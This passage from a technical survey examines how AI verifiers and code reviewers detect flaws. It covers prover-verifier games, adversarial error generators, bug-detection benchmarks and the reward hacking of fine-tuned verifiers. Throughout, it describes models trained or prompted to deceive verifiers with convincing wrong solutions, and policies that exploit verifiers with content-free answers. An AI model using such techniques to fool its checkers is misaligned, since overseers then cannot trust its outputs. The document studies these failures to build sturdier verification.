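The experiment measures repair, so it provides only indirect evidence about detection. A repair agent receives a description of the problem and knows that the code contains a bug, so it does not have to decide whether to leave correct code alone, which is half of a verifier's job. Practice in tracing a fault through several files might also help a verifier, but *BugPilot* does not test this.

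### Bugs that reviewers caught and bugs that they missed

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides current evidence on bug detection in real projects. Its benchmark, CRBugBench, consists of pull requests that each introduced a known bug. In half of its 1,000 open-source cases, a human reviewer pointed out the bug and the developers fixed it before merging. In the other half, the developers merged the change with the bug in it, and the bug was reported and fixed later.

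The agent under test can explore the project as it stood at the time, but nobody tells it that there is a bug. It writes a list of comments in order of severity. Yang and colleagues count a bug as caught if one of the top five comments identifies it, in the judgement of at least two of three language models. These are the results for four of the ten models they tested:

| Model | Bugs found by people before merging | Bugs found by people after merging |
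|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% |

All ten models scored 15 to 23 points lower on the bugs that had got through. This gap shows how much recall can vary between two sets of natural bugs from the same group of projects. It does not measure how much training on the wrong source hurts performance, because Yang and colleagues did not train any of the models.

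The likely reason is selection. The first set includes only bugs that somebody noticed while reading the proposed change, so it favours bugs that a careful reader can see. The second set contains bugs that got past review. Opus 5's recall would be about 80% on a benchmark built only from review comments and 64% on one built only from later fixes. Its overall figure of 71.9% depends on the equal split between the two. Even 64% may be too high, since both sets omit bugs that nobody has reported.

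Labeling errors may explain some of the gap. For the second set, Yang and colleagues had to trace each bug to the change that introduced it, starting from the change that last touched the faulty lines. If that change had only tidied a line that was already wrong, a reviewer who found nothing wrong with the change would be recorded as missing the bug. They used a language model to remove such cases, a step the first set did not need. A manual check of 40 bugs found 37 valid.

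Within the benchmark, the odds of detection were 2.6 times as high for bugs visible in the changed lines as for bugs that required other files, knowledge of the project or a test run. This estimate adjusts for the size of the change, the severity of the bug and other factors. Bugs inserted with a one-line edit will often be visible in the changed lines, so high recall on them may be weak evidence of high recall on other bugs.

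Yang and colleagues also tested agents on 800 cases from two large private codebases, where performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. This difference explained about a fifth of the fall. The private code was also certainly absent from the models' training data, while the open-source projects were public. An agent can therefore face different kinds of natural bug in different codebases.

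### Recall without a false alarm rate

Every case in CRBugBench contains a bug, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an agent objects to a correct change, which matters for judging progress. Between February and July 2026, the best recall within five comments rose from 47.7%, with Opus 4.6, to 71.9%, with Opus 5. But Opus 4.6 wrote about two comments per review, and Opus 5 wrote about six. Counting only the top comment, recall rose from about 36% to 42%. Much of the gain within five comments therefore came from comments further down the list, and recall does not measure how many of those were wrong.

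*CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) measured precision as well as recall on 174 pull requests that each introduced a known bug. A reviewer built on GPT-5.2 had a recall of 27% and a precision of 3.6%. When it was told to look again for anything it had missed, recall rose to 33% and precision to 5.1%.

These precisions resemble those of the early detectors but mean something different, because Pereira and colleagues counted a comment as a hit only if it identified the one known bug. A correct comment about another problem lowered the score. The first reviewer's figures imply about 7.6 comments per pull request, and at that rate even a reviewer that caught every known bug once would have a precision of only 13%. A language model that judged all the comments rated 84% of the first reviewer's as hits or valid suggestions, but only 66% after the second look. The second look therefore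 found more known bugs but also produced a larger share of mistaken or trivial comments, even though precision rose.

### Code reviewers in daily use

Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's later code reviewer checks every internal pull request at the company, and that over 80% of developers' reactions to it are positive. It performed significantly better with access to the whole repository than with only the changed lines, which fits the CRBugBench result on visibility. They also found that deployment revealed complexities that fixed benchmarks had missed. According to a summary by the software company ZenML, the system reviews over 100,000 external pull requests a day, and OpenAI's own developers change their code in response to 52.7% of its comments.

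These figures measure how people respond to the reviewer's comments. They resemble precision, although developers may also act on a wrong comment, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that developers could come to rely on the reviewer too much. Neither reactions nor code changes measure recall, because people can't respond to a comment the reviewer didn't make. The figures also don't compare the bugs the reviewer was trained on with those it encounters in use.

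The missing recall matters especially here because the same Codex model both writes and reviews code. When it reviews its own work, the errors are on-policy, and it may miss them for the same reasons it made them. Developers' reactions would not reveal a missed bug unless they found it themselves. Bugs that surface later would reveal what the reviewer missed, and Yang and colleagues recommend that developers build a benchmark from their own project's history, the way CRBugBench was built.

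## Verifiers tested against adversaries they were not trained on

An adversary trained alongside a verifier is a poor test of the verifier's robustness, because the verifier may only have learned to recognise that adversary's solutions. A better test is to freeze the verifier and train a new adversary against it. When Kirchner and colleagues did this, verifiers trained on adversarial flaws took longer to fool than verifiers trained only on natural errors. However, all the new adversaries came from the same model family as the provers that produced the training errors.

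### Freezing the verifier

Anil and colleagues used this kind of test on two small tasks. They did not trust a verifier's accuracy during the game, because the verifier might have relied on an incidental cue in the prover's messages. They also wanted verifiers to remain reliable against provers more capable than the ones in training.

In one task, the prover sees a 0 or a 1 and always claims it saw a 1. It sends one of 16 symbols to the verifier, which sees nothing else. The rules forbid the prover from sending "1" when it saw a 0, so a verifier that accepts only when it receives a "1" never accepts a false claim. In the other task, the prover sees a 10 × 10 grid of red and blue squares containing a plus sign, and always claims that the plus is blue. The verifier can look at only part of the grid, and the prover can use its message to tell the verifier where to look.

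After training, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and attacked it in two ways. First, they trained the prover against it for 500 steps. Second, they adjusted the message directly, without the prover, to maximize the verifier's chance of accepting, which can find messages the prover might never send. For comparison, they also attacked verifiers trained with a fully collaborative prover, which always argued for the right answer.

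| | Trained in the game | Trained with a collaborative prover |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 100% | 100% |
| False claims rejected, retrained prover | 100% | 0% |
| False claims rejected, optimised messages | 100% (bits), 99% (plus signs) | 0% |

Anil and colleagues label the rejection figures as precision, but a verifier that accepts every true claim cannot have a precision of zero. Their captions also use the term "specificity", meaning the share of false claims rejected, which fits the numbers.

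The collaboratively trained verifier had never received a false claim, so it could learn to accept every message, and the earlier bound on the miss rate did not apply.

The results for game-trained verifiers are weaker evidence than they look, because Anil and colleagues used the attacks to help choose which verifiers to report. In the first task, they kept training until the frozen verifier passed. In the second, they picked the checkpoint that did best against optimised messages and reported the best of four runs, since performance fluctuated throughout training. The 99% result therefore shows that the game can produce a robust verifier, but not that a typical run will.

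### Training rounds on school mathematics

In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues applied the game to language models from the GPT-4 family, using grade-school math problems with known answers. They trained the prover on half of the problems and the verifier on the other half. They measured a verifier's size by its pre-training compute relative to the prover's, so a verifier of size 10⁻³ had a thousandth of the prover's pre-training compute.

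In each round, the verifier first learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones. The prover then trains against that verifier by reinforcement learning, with an equal chance of playing the helpful or the sneaky role on each problem. Both models restart from their original weights every round, and only the verifier's training data carries over.

In round 0, all of this data comes from the base prover, which has not yet been trained in the game. Its wrong solutions are natural errors, as OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) confirms. In later rounds, solutions by provers trained in earlier rounds replace some of the base prover's, with an equal share from each of those rounds. Half of the solutions from each source are correct. The number of solutions per problem and the amount of verifier training stay constant.

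The mixture forces the sneaky prover to change. OpenAI explains that once the prover's successful tricks are in the verifier's training data, they no longer convince the next verifier, so the next prover has to find new ones.

The verifier's score for a solution, V, can be any number. For a pair of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one wrong, the training loss is

−log σ(V(correct) − V(wrong))

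plus a small penalty for scores far from zero. The function σ turns the correct solution's lead into a probability. A lead of 2 gives 88%, and a tie gives 50%. Training therefore rewards the verifier for ranking solutions correctly, without setting a threshold for acceptance.

### Three rewards for the prover

Kirchner and colleagues tried three rewards. In the formulas, as in the theorem, a solution "fits" if it suits the prover's role. V′ is the solution's score minus the average score in its batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role.

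**Signed relative convincingness (SRC)** = V′ if V′ > 0 and the solution fits; −V′ if V′ > 0 and it does not fit; −1 if V′ ≤ 0

**Correctness-gated convincingness (CGC)** = V if the solution fits; −2 if it does not

**Goodharting** = V, whether the solution is correct or wrong

The name of the third comes from Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. To see how the rewards differ, suppose a prover writes three solutions in the sneaky role, with an average score of 1:

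| Invented solution | V | V′ | SRC | CGC | Goodharting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.7 | 1.7 | −1.7 | −2 | 2.7 |
| Wrong but convincing | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −1.5 | −2.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

SRC and CGC both favour the convincing wrong solution. SRC prioritises convincingness by giving a flat penalty to below-average scores, while CGC prioritises the role by giving the same penalty to any solution that doesn't fit it. The goodharting reward is highest for the correct solution here, so it encourages a prover to switch to wrong solutions only if the prover finds some with even higher scores.

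### What was new in each attack

In the main experiment, which used SRC, the sneaky prover needed more and more steps to fool the verifier as the rounds went on. But the helpful and sneaky provers were one model with different instructions, so training for one role could interfere with the other. Kirchner and colleagues suspect this interference is why the helpful prover's accuracy fell at the end of each round. The extra steps might therefore have come from the shared weights rather than a better verifier.

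To find out, they trained separate sneaky provers against the verifiers from five rounds, using each reward in turn:

| Attack | What differed from training | When the attack counted as successful |
|---|---|---|
| SRC | The sneaky prover shared no weights with a helpful one | 95% of its solutions were wrong, and these scored as highly on average as the helpful prover's correct solutions |
| CGC | Separate weights and a different reward | The same |
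| Goodharting | Separate weights and no requirement to be wrong | Fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct |

All three adversaries took more steps to succeed against verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to exploit. After round 0, none of the attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers of size 10⁻². The SRC and goodharting adversaries could still exploit verifiers of size 10⁻³ until round 4.

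These results measure how much training an attack needs, not the verifier's miss rate. An adversary that fails within 8,000 steps might succeed with more training. An attack can also fail to meet the success criterion while producing many wrong solutions that the verifier would accept. Suppose the helpful prover's correct solutions score 2 on average, and 40% of a sneaky prover's wrong solutions score 3 while the rest score −1. The sneaky prover's average is only 0.6, so the attack has not succeeded, even though 40% of its solutions outscore the average correct one.

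The criterion for SRC and CGC has an advantage over recall alone because a verifier can't pass by giving everything a low score; the comparison is with its scores for correct solutions. However, those solutions come from the helpful prover of the same round. If later helpful provers wrote more convincing solutions, the sneaky prover had to reach a higher score, which may account for some of the extra steps. The goodharting criterion uses a fixed threshold, and that attack also took longer in later rounds.

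The small verifiers may have resisted CGC because their skill transfers to a new reward, or only because CGC is a slower way to attack. When Kirchner and colleagues trained with CGC, the sneaky prover quickly learned to write wrong solutions, but those solutions became convincing more slowly than with SRC.

A failed goodharting attack is also only limited evidence that the verifier is robust. Wrong solutions that would fool it may still exist, since the prover had no incentive to find them when correct solutions scored just as well. But this attack is the closest to the ordinary use of a verifier in reinforcement learning, where the model isn't told to give wrong answers but may drift towards ones that score highly.

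### Natural errors alone or with adversarial flaws

The rounds also allow a comparison of training sources. The round 0 verifier was trained only on the base prover's solutions, so its training data contained only natural errors. Later verifiers started from the same weights and had the same amount of training, but on a mixture of natural errors and adversarial flaws. The difference between the round 0 verifier's resistance to new adversaries and that of later verifiers therefore comes from the mixture, not extra training.

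For verifiers of size 10⁻², this difference was enough to defeat every attack within the 8,000 steps. So training on natural errors alone prepared verifiers poorly for an adversary, even one that started from the model that made those errors. Which part of the mixture helped is less clear. Besides the sneaky provers' flaws, it contained solutions by several helpful provers, and the greater variety of styles may have made the verifier less dependent on any one style.

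Kirchner and colleagues also chose the mixture's proportions by checking whether robustness rose during training. They did this only for verifiers of size 10⁻³ and used the same proportions for the other sizes. Some of the rise at 10⁻³ may therefore result from that choice, but this is less of a concern at 10⁻², where robustness improved more.

The benefit disappeared for very small and very large verifiers. Training was unstable with a verifier of size 10⁻⁴, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poor training settings, but they suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. If so, a model that reviews its own work, as Codex does at OpenAI, may have the same weakness.

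### Verifiers trained against a different reward

In another version of the game, the provers had no roles and always earned the goodharting reward. Each round ended when fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were correct. The next verifier then trained on correct and wrong solutions from every stage of that prover's training.

Kirchner and colleagues attacked these verifiers with new SRC and CGC adversaries as well. Together with the main experiment, this gives a rough transfer matrix, in which the entries describe how the number of steps to a successful attack changed over the rounds:

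| | SRC attack | CGC attack | Goodharting attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier trained against SRC provers | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Verifier trained against goodharting provers | Rose in some cases | Rose in some cases | Generally rose |

Training a verifier against provers that had to be wrong seems to have transferred better to goodharting provers, which were rewarded only for a high score, than the reverse. One possible reason is that a goodharting prover explores wrong solutions only once they start to outscore correct ones, so the verifier may see fewer kinds of convincing error.

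The comparison is loose, though, because Kirchner and colleagues tuned the two data mixtures separately and ended the training rounds by different rules. They also tried the SRC and CGC attacks on only two sizes of goodharting-trained verifier, 10⁻³ and 3 × 10⁻³, and the smaller had benefited less from goodharting training.

### How far the held-out tests reach

The adversaries in these tests were new models, but they were fairly similar to the training provers. They belonged to the same family and worked on the same type of problem, and none of their flaws came from a program or a person. Kirchner and colleagues suggest adding standard attacks from research on adversarial robustness. Grade-school mathematics is also easy and its solutions are fairly uniform, so a verifier handles less variety than it would in code or research mathematics.

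One further test did use natural errors. For each problem, Kirchner and colleagues sampled up to 2,560 solutions from the current helpful prover and gave the verifier equal numbers of correct and wrong ones. They then measured the share of problems on which the verifier scored a correct solution highest. The equal split means a random choice would be right half the time, and it prevents a more accurate prover from making the verifier look better.

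Verifiers from later rounds chose correct solutions more often. But each verifier judged solutions from its own round's helpful prover, so the solutions changed along with the verifier. That prover had trained against the verifier, with a penalty for wrong solutions that scored above average. This would tend to remove the natural errors most likely to fool the verifier and leave those that are easier to catch. Testing all the verifiers on one fixed set of solutions would show how much of the gain came from better verifiers rather than easier errors.

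Even with a fixed set, this would not test transfer from adversarial flaws to natural errors, because the training mixture included the base prover's natural errors in every round. Testing this transfer would require a verifier trained only on the sneaky provers' flaws.

### Sneaky provers as a source of flaws for critics

The game also produces a sneaky prover, whose wrong solutions could be used to train other verifiers. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using it as a tampering model for critics, in place of the contractors who inserted bugs for CriticGPT.

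The flaws did change over the rounds. In one of OpenAI's examples, the problem is to find the age of Shawna's father, who is five times as old as Shawna. Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, who is three, so her father is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover correctly worked out that Shawna was 9 but multiplied 9 by 5 and got 36. In round 3, it made Shawna five times as old as Aliya, and the remaining calculations were correct. Checking the arithmetic is enough to catch the first error but not the second, which shows only when the solution is compared with the problem.

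To measure the change more generally, Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate short portions of each wrong solution. The lowest rating stayed very low, so GPT-4 could still find a flaw. But the average rating rose, which suggests that the flaws became confined to smaller parts of the solution. In a pilot study, people with a one-minute limit were also less accurate at judging sneaky solutions from later rounds. But the same ten people saw the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue or practice could have affected the trend.

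Nobody in this experiment trained a critic on these flaws. The contractors' labels were reliable because there was a known bug to grade critiques against, and a sneaky prover does not supply one. The answer key shows only that a sneaky solution's final answer is wrong, so someone would still have to find the flaw before grading the critiques. GPT-4's ratings might help find it in school mathematics, but the method is most useful where the grader cannot easily spot the flaw.

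A sneaky prover may also fail to produce errors that other sources would provide. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of flawed solutions with expert annotations, models introduced flaws into answers to difficult science questions, and experts reviewed and often rewrote them. The researchers hope these flaws include kinds of errors that adversarial training would not produce. That seems plausible, because training does not reward a sneaky prover for errors that its own verifier catches, even if another verifier would miss them.

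### Later versions of the game

Kim and Lee's 2026 version of the game used small open models, with Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier and Llama-2-7b-chat as the prover. To avoid the loss of accuracy that comes from training one model to be both correct and easy to check, they first trained a solver for accuracy and froze it. A faithful translator then rewrote the solver's solutions in a form the verifier could check, while a sneaky translator received the right answer and wrote solutions supporting a different one.

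This worked for accuracy, as the faithful translator's answers were correct 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver and 22.3% for a prover trained by a method close to Kirchner and colleagues' original. The evidence on robustness is much more limited. The sneaky translator needed more steps in round 2 than in round 1 to produce convincing wrong solutions, from which Kim and Lee infer that the verifier had improved.

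The verifier was not tested on an unfamiliar adversary. The round 2 translator was a fresh training run, but it had the same base model, reward and instructions as the translator whose solutions were already in the verifier's training data. The data mixture was also weighted towards recent adversaries. Each round had twice the weight of the one before, so the newest round always supplied more than half of the mixture. This weighting may help the verifier against the next version of the same adversary without helping it against others.

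Kim and Lee's reproduction of the original game gives some support to the OpenAI result. In round 4, the sneaky prover failed to match the helpful prover's scores, and they stopped the training. But they changed the reward, the learning algorithm and the verifier's loss, and gave the sneaky prover the correct answer. They also did not run separate attacks on a frozen verifier, which were the most informative part of the original experiment.

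One of Kim and Lee's examples suggests that adversarial flaws that fool a trained verifier can resemble natural errors. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, for a total of 168. Before training, the solver answered 126 because it left out the final addition. After eight rounds, the sneaky translator left out the same step and gave the same wrong answer. A single example can't show how common this is.

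Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, combined planted bugs with adversarial arguments. They had GPT-4o-mini insert subtle bugs into human solutions to programming problems and kept only the bugs that made a program fail a test. In their main game, a GPT-4o prover tries to get every program accepted, buggy or not, and a GPT-4o-mini verifier can question it over several turns. After eight rounds of training, the verifiers in this game and a related one with two provers were about 11% more accurate than a verifier trained alone.

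Hammond and Adam-Day also ran the trained models ten times on each test program and counted the programs on which the verifier was wrong all ten times. Most versions of the game did much better on this measure than the verifier trained alone. The test programs were new, but the prover was the one from training, and the bugs were planted by the same method as in training.

Recent tests with more capable models have mostly used prompted adversaries. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the correct answers to 198 difficult science questions and instructed it to defend a wrong answer to each. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged Sonnet's case without knowing about the deception, and accepted the wrong answer in 12 runs (6.1%). When Sonnet was also instructed to keep up a convincing defence and knew that the verifier was a smaller model, Haiku accepted the wrong answer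 in 18 runs (9.1%). The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Haiku had no special training for this task, so the result provides little evidence about training sources, but it is a useful baseline for a current model. The baseline is probably generous because Sonnet followed fixed instructions, whereas Kirchner and colleagues' adversaries learned over thousands of training steps what their verifier would accept. The researchers who tested Haiku say that the two strategies do not cover every prover that could adapt to the verifier. A related method, *Trust but Verify* (2026; not the survey with a similar title), also uses models with no special training and offers no formal guarantee of soundness. It hides the verifier's reasoning from the prover, which makes adaptation harder but does not make the verifier better at finding flaws.

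An untrained baseline matters because training can make a verifier easier to fool. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), one type of adversarial answer fooled a small mathematics verifier 21.7% of the time before fine-tuning and 35% afterwards.

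## Transfer between adversarial flaws and ordinary errors

Two methods from 2025 train a verifier against an adversary, and both reportedly improve its detection of ordinary errors, although much of the gain may come from the supply of new errors rather than from the adversary's learning. Transfer from ordinary errors to adversarial flaws looks worse. Fine-tuning made one verifier more accurate on ordinary answers, but its rewards became misleading after a model had trained against it for about 450 iterations.

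### A generator that rewrites correct steps

APRM, which Juneja and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, starts with two copies of Llama-3.1-8B. One copy, the generator, rewrites a single step of a reference solution to a mathematics problem. The other, the PRM, reads the problem, the earlier steps and the rewritten step, and judges whether that step is correct. An automatic check supplies the true label. The PRM earns +1 for a right judgement and −1 for a wrong one. If the step to be rewritten is "25% of 48 is 12" from the notebook problem, the generator's rewards are:

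| Rewritten step | True label | PRM's judgement | Generator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of 48 is 12 | Correct | Either | −1 |
| 25% of 48 is 14 | Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Only two notebooks get the discount, and 25% of 8 is 2 | Wrong | Correct | +1 |

The −1 reward discourages the generator from leaving the step correct, but it also makes subtle errors risky. Suppose crude errors are always wrong and the PRM accepts 10% of them, for an average reward of 0.10. If the generator attempts subtler errors, perhaps only 70% are actually wrong, and the PRM accepts 60% of those. The average reward is then 0.42 − 0.30 = 0.12, barely more than for crude errors.

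The automatic check compares the new step with the reference step without using a language model as a judge. It first requires the two steps to be similar but not identical, within limits on length, wording and meaning. It then looks for differences in formulas or values, illegal operations such as division by zero, theorems applied where their conditions don't hold, and inconsistent units. Comparing with only one reference step can go wrong when other steps are also valid. For example, "The customer pays 75% of 48, which is 36" is a correct next line, but its value differs from the reference step's 12. Juneja and colleagues do not report how often the check agrees with people.

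The generator and the PRM take turns training, each getting five updates while the other stays fixed. Half of the solution steps the PRM trains on are reference steps, and half are errors by current and past versions of the generator. All the correct steps therefore come from one source and all the wrong ones from another, so the PRM could learn to recognise the source instead of the error. The adversarial training makes this less likely, since a generator with a recognisable style would earn little reward. The limit on rewording also helps by keeping most of the original text.

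The generator's errors became subtler, much as the sneaky prover's did in Kirchner and colleagues' game. In a problem about rolling a die twice, the generator at first miscounted the odd faces. Later it calculated the chance of success correctly for each of two cases but weighted them equally, although one case was twice as likely as the other.

### Smaller gains than the headline figures

Juneja and colleagues tested the PRM by using it to guide four solvers from the GPT-OSS and Gemma 3 model families, which could try each step up to five times. The solvers made natural errors, so the tests measure transfer from adversarial flaws, but only through the accuracy of the final answers. The strongest competing PRM was ReST-MCTS, which was trained on steps, including natural errors, that a model wrote during a tree search. Juneja and colleagues rebuilt it on the same Llama model.

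| Benchmark | APRM's lead over ReST-MCTS, average of four solvers |
|---|---|
| MATH500 (same collection as the training problems) | −0.9 points |
| JEEBench | +3.1 |
| OlympiadBench | +5.2 |
| AIME25 | +2.6 |
| AMC | +1.6 |

These leads average 2.3 points. The paper claims 3.4 points overall and 5.3 on JEEBench, but no solver gained more than 4.7 points on JEEBench, so the average there can't be 5.3. The paper also claims that ReST-MCTS becomes worse than prompting alone when it guides the larger Gemma model. That claim relies on a printed average of 72.6% for ReST-MCTS, but the five scores behind it average 79.9%, about two points higher than the prompting method's average.

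APRM had no advantage on problems like those in its training set and a modest one on less familiar problems. On science questions, it scored 1.2 to 1.7 points higher than ReST-MCTS. But when the smallest solver answered these questions, a prompting method without a trained PRM beat both by more than four points.

A more direct test used part of PRM800K, a collection of model-written solutions in which people labelled every step. APRM had higher precision and recall than the other methods, and a different threshold alone would be unlikely to improve both.

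The PRM's remaining mistakes included accepting several misapplied theorems. In one case, a solver used a test for alternating series on a series whose terms did not alternate in sign. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their generator was too small to produce errors of this kind. The automatic check may also be responsible. If it fails to detect that a theorem doesn't apply, it labels the step correct, and the generator loses a point even though it produced a deceptive error.

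### A critic that had already seen natural errors

*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets up a similar game for a critic. This project is separate from the self-verification training by another Chen and colleagues. Both players in the game are copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A sneaky generator rewrites a correct step from a model's solution, and the critic writes a short analysis that ends in a verdict.

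SPC confirms that the new step is wrong with a stricter form of the repeated-completion method described earlier. The model that wrote the solution must succeed in at least 75% of its attempts from the original step and in none from the rewritten one. This rule avoids many labelling mistakes but excludes errors that a solver would notice and repair. If the critic catches a confirmed error, it gets +1 and the generator gets −1. If the critic misses the error, it gets −1 and the generator gets +1. The generator also gets −1 when its step does not harm the solution.

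Neither player started from scratch. The generator first learned from pairs of correct and wrong steps in PRM800K, and the critic from about 21,800 critiques that agreed with PRM800K's human labels. The critic before the game, at round 0, had therefore trained on natural errors only. Chen and colleagues tested it and its successors on equal numbers of correct and wrong steps from three sets of natural errors:

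| Test | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench, average accuracy | 70.8% | 76.8% | 77.7% |
| PRM800K, average accuracy | 71.0% | 72.8% | 75.8% |
| PRM800K, recall | 74.2% | 86.1% | 76.9% |
| PRM800K, false alarm rate | 32.2% | 40.6% | 25.2% |
| DeltaBench, average accuracy | 54.9% | 58.8% | 60.5% |
| DeltaBench, recall | 64.0% | 49.3% | 52.8% |
| DeltaBench, false alarm rate | 54.1% | 31.6% | 31.8% |

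By round 2, the critic caught more errors on PRM800K and raised fewer false alarms than before the game. On DeltaBench, which contains long solutions by reasoning models, it caught fewer errors than before, and its average accuracy rose only because it raised far fewer false alarms. A developer who cares mostly about missed errors in long reasoning would have little reason to prefer the round 2 critic without first adjusting it to flag more steps.

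Solvers also reached more right answers when they retried steps the critic marked as wrong. With Qwen2.5-32B and a majority vote over five solutions, accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose to 23.3%, compared with 16.7% for a PRM trained on PRM800K. That is a difference of two problems out of 30.

### The adversary or the fresh data

Most of SPC's gain on ProcessBench came before the generator had learned anything from the game. The critic's accuracy rose by 6.9 points over two rounds, and 6.0 of those points came in round 1, when the original generator produced every error. That generator had been trained to imitate errors from PRM800K but had not yet been rewarded for deceiving the critic. The training did favour difficult cases, because Chen and colleagues had the critic judge each step four times and used steps on which it gave both right and wrong verdicts. Without this pairing of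 right and wrong verdicts, accuracy still reached 75.0%. A good source of planted errors, combined with reinforcement learning on the critic's verdicts, may therefore explain much of the improvement.

Adding newer data did not always help. For round 2, Chen and colleagues first used errors from a game between the updated generator and the updated critic. The generator won only 13.2% of the time, and adding this data cut the critic's accuracy from 76.8% to 72.0%. They then matched the updated generator with the original critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time. Training on that data along with the round 1 data gave the final accuracy of 77.7%. They suspect the critic learned little from the lopsided game's errors, which led it to overfit.

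APRM provides similar evidence. Its full version includes an entropy bonus, which rewards variety in each player's output, and a learning rule that uses previous gradients to keep the two players' strategies from cycling. With GPT-OSS-20B as the solver, the full version averaged 84.7% on three benchmarks. It averaged 80.4% without the entropy bonus and 78.7% without the learning rule, both below ReST-MCTS's 81.3% on the same benchmarks. An adversary that keeps producing new errors can thus be worse for training than a static set of natural errors.

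Replacing the 8-billion-parameter generator with a 13-billion-parameter one helped more than enlarging the PRM. Juneja and colleagues suggest that a larger generator exposes the PRM to a broader range of errors. But the larger generator was Llama 2, an older model, so some of the benefit may have come from switching models rather than from the increase in size.

Neither team ran the most useful control, which would freeze the generator and train a second verifier on the same number of its errors. APRM's comparison includes a baseline labelled "Hard Neg.", which may have used a fixed set of difficult wrong steps. It trailed APRM by 3.3 points with one solver and 5.6 with another. But Juneja and colleagues don't explain how they built it, so the result doesn't show whether the generator needs to keep learning. In their ICML summary, they say that a checker trained on fixed mistakes tends to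 miss new or subtler ones, which is plausible but not established by this comparison.

### A more accurate verifier that gave worse rewards

*From Accuracy to Robustness* examines what happens when a model is trained against a verifier that learned from ordinary answers. Its verifiers have an easier task than a PRM because they see the reference answer and only have to decide whether a model's answer matches it. A rule-based program almost never accepts wrong answers, but it rejects about 14% of correct ones, often because of unexpected formatting. The researchers therefore had a small language model recheck the answers it rejected.

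The verifier was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, tested both as released and after fine-tuning for verification. Fine-tuning made it a better verifier by the usual standard. Among answers that the program had rejected, the fine-tuned model accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%.

The researchers then used each verifier to reward Qwen2.5-7B as it learned mathematics. At regular intervals they had GPT-4o judge the answers to 1,000 training problems. GPT-4o served as the oracle, and its judgements agreed closely with those of two human annotators. The results for the trained model's best accuracy on mathematics benchmarks were:

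| Source of reward | Best average accuracy | Reward compared with the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 55.0% | Stayed close |
| Rules and the untrained verifier | 57.3% | Stayed close |
| Rules and the fine-tuned verifier | 55.6% | Parted after about 450 iterations |

After the split, the fine-tuned verifier's rewards rose sharply while the oracle's fell steeply. The model had begun producing certain responses with no mathematical content that the verifier accepted, and the model's accuracy eventually collapsed. A test on ordinary answers did not reveal this problem, because ordinary answers rarely resemble those responses.

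The untrained verifier was stable but still vulnerable. When the researchers wrote deceptive answers to 471 problems, some of the simplest fooled it more than 20% of the time. They suggest that Qwen2.5-7B was too weak to discover these weaknesses during training. Fine-tuning the verifier made five of six representative kinds of deception succeed more often. It halved the success rate of the sixth, even though this was one of the kinds the model had used against the fine-tuned verifier. How often known tricks fool a verifier is therefore an uncertain guide to what a model will exploit.

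Fine-tuning on ordinary answers doesn't always produce a verifier that is easy to fool. xVerify, another fine-tuned model, gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning. Its 3-billion-parameter version was more accurate than the verifier that failed, and the same kinds of deception fooled it about 1% of the time or less. When it supplied the reward, the gap from the oracle stayed below 0.004. The 0.5-billion-parameter version also resisted the deceptive answers, so size probably doesn't explain the resistance. The researchers think written reasoning gives an attacker more to manipulate, but xVerify's different training data could also explain the result.

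### How training turns natural errors into adversarial ones

A model trained with reinforcement learning makes natural errors at first, and the verifier misses a few of them by chance. Training then makes every accepted response more likely, including the wrong ones, so the remaining errors are increasingly ones the verifier misses.

A formula that Juneja and colleagues use for their generator shows how large the effect can become. Suppose that a policy earns 1 for an accepted response and 0 for a rejected one, minus a penalty of τ times its distance from the original model (measured by the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions). The best policy under this reward multiplies the original probability of each accepted response by k = e^(1/τ), leaves the rejected ones alone, and then rescales everything to add up to one. If the verifier originally missed a share m of the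 wrong responses to a problem, its new miss rate is

m × k / (m × k + 1 − m)

With an original miss rate of 0.1%, the result depends heavily on the size of the penalty:

| Penalty weight τ | k | Miss rate at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 | 96% |

The verifier is the same in every row, and only the mix of errors changes. Here k replaces C, the largest ratio between the two sources, in the earlier bound on the miss rate. A strong penalty therefore gives some protection but also limits how much the policy can learn. In practice the weight can be far smaller than any in this table. Juneja and colleagues used 0.01 when training a solver with their PRM's scores as part of the reward, though they scaled that reward differently.

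The danger is greatest on problems that the policy can't solve. When the policy sometimes finds the right answer, training makes correct responses and flawed responses that the verifier accepts more likely by the same factor, so the flawed ones don't displace the correct ones. When it never finds the right answer, only flawed responses are rewarded. If the verifier accepts one kind of flawed response on any problem, such as a response with no mathematics in it, the policy can start giving that response to problems it could have solved.

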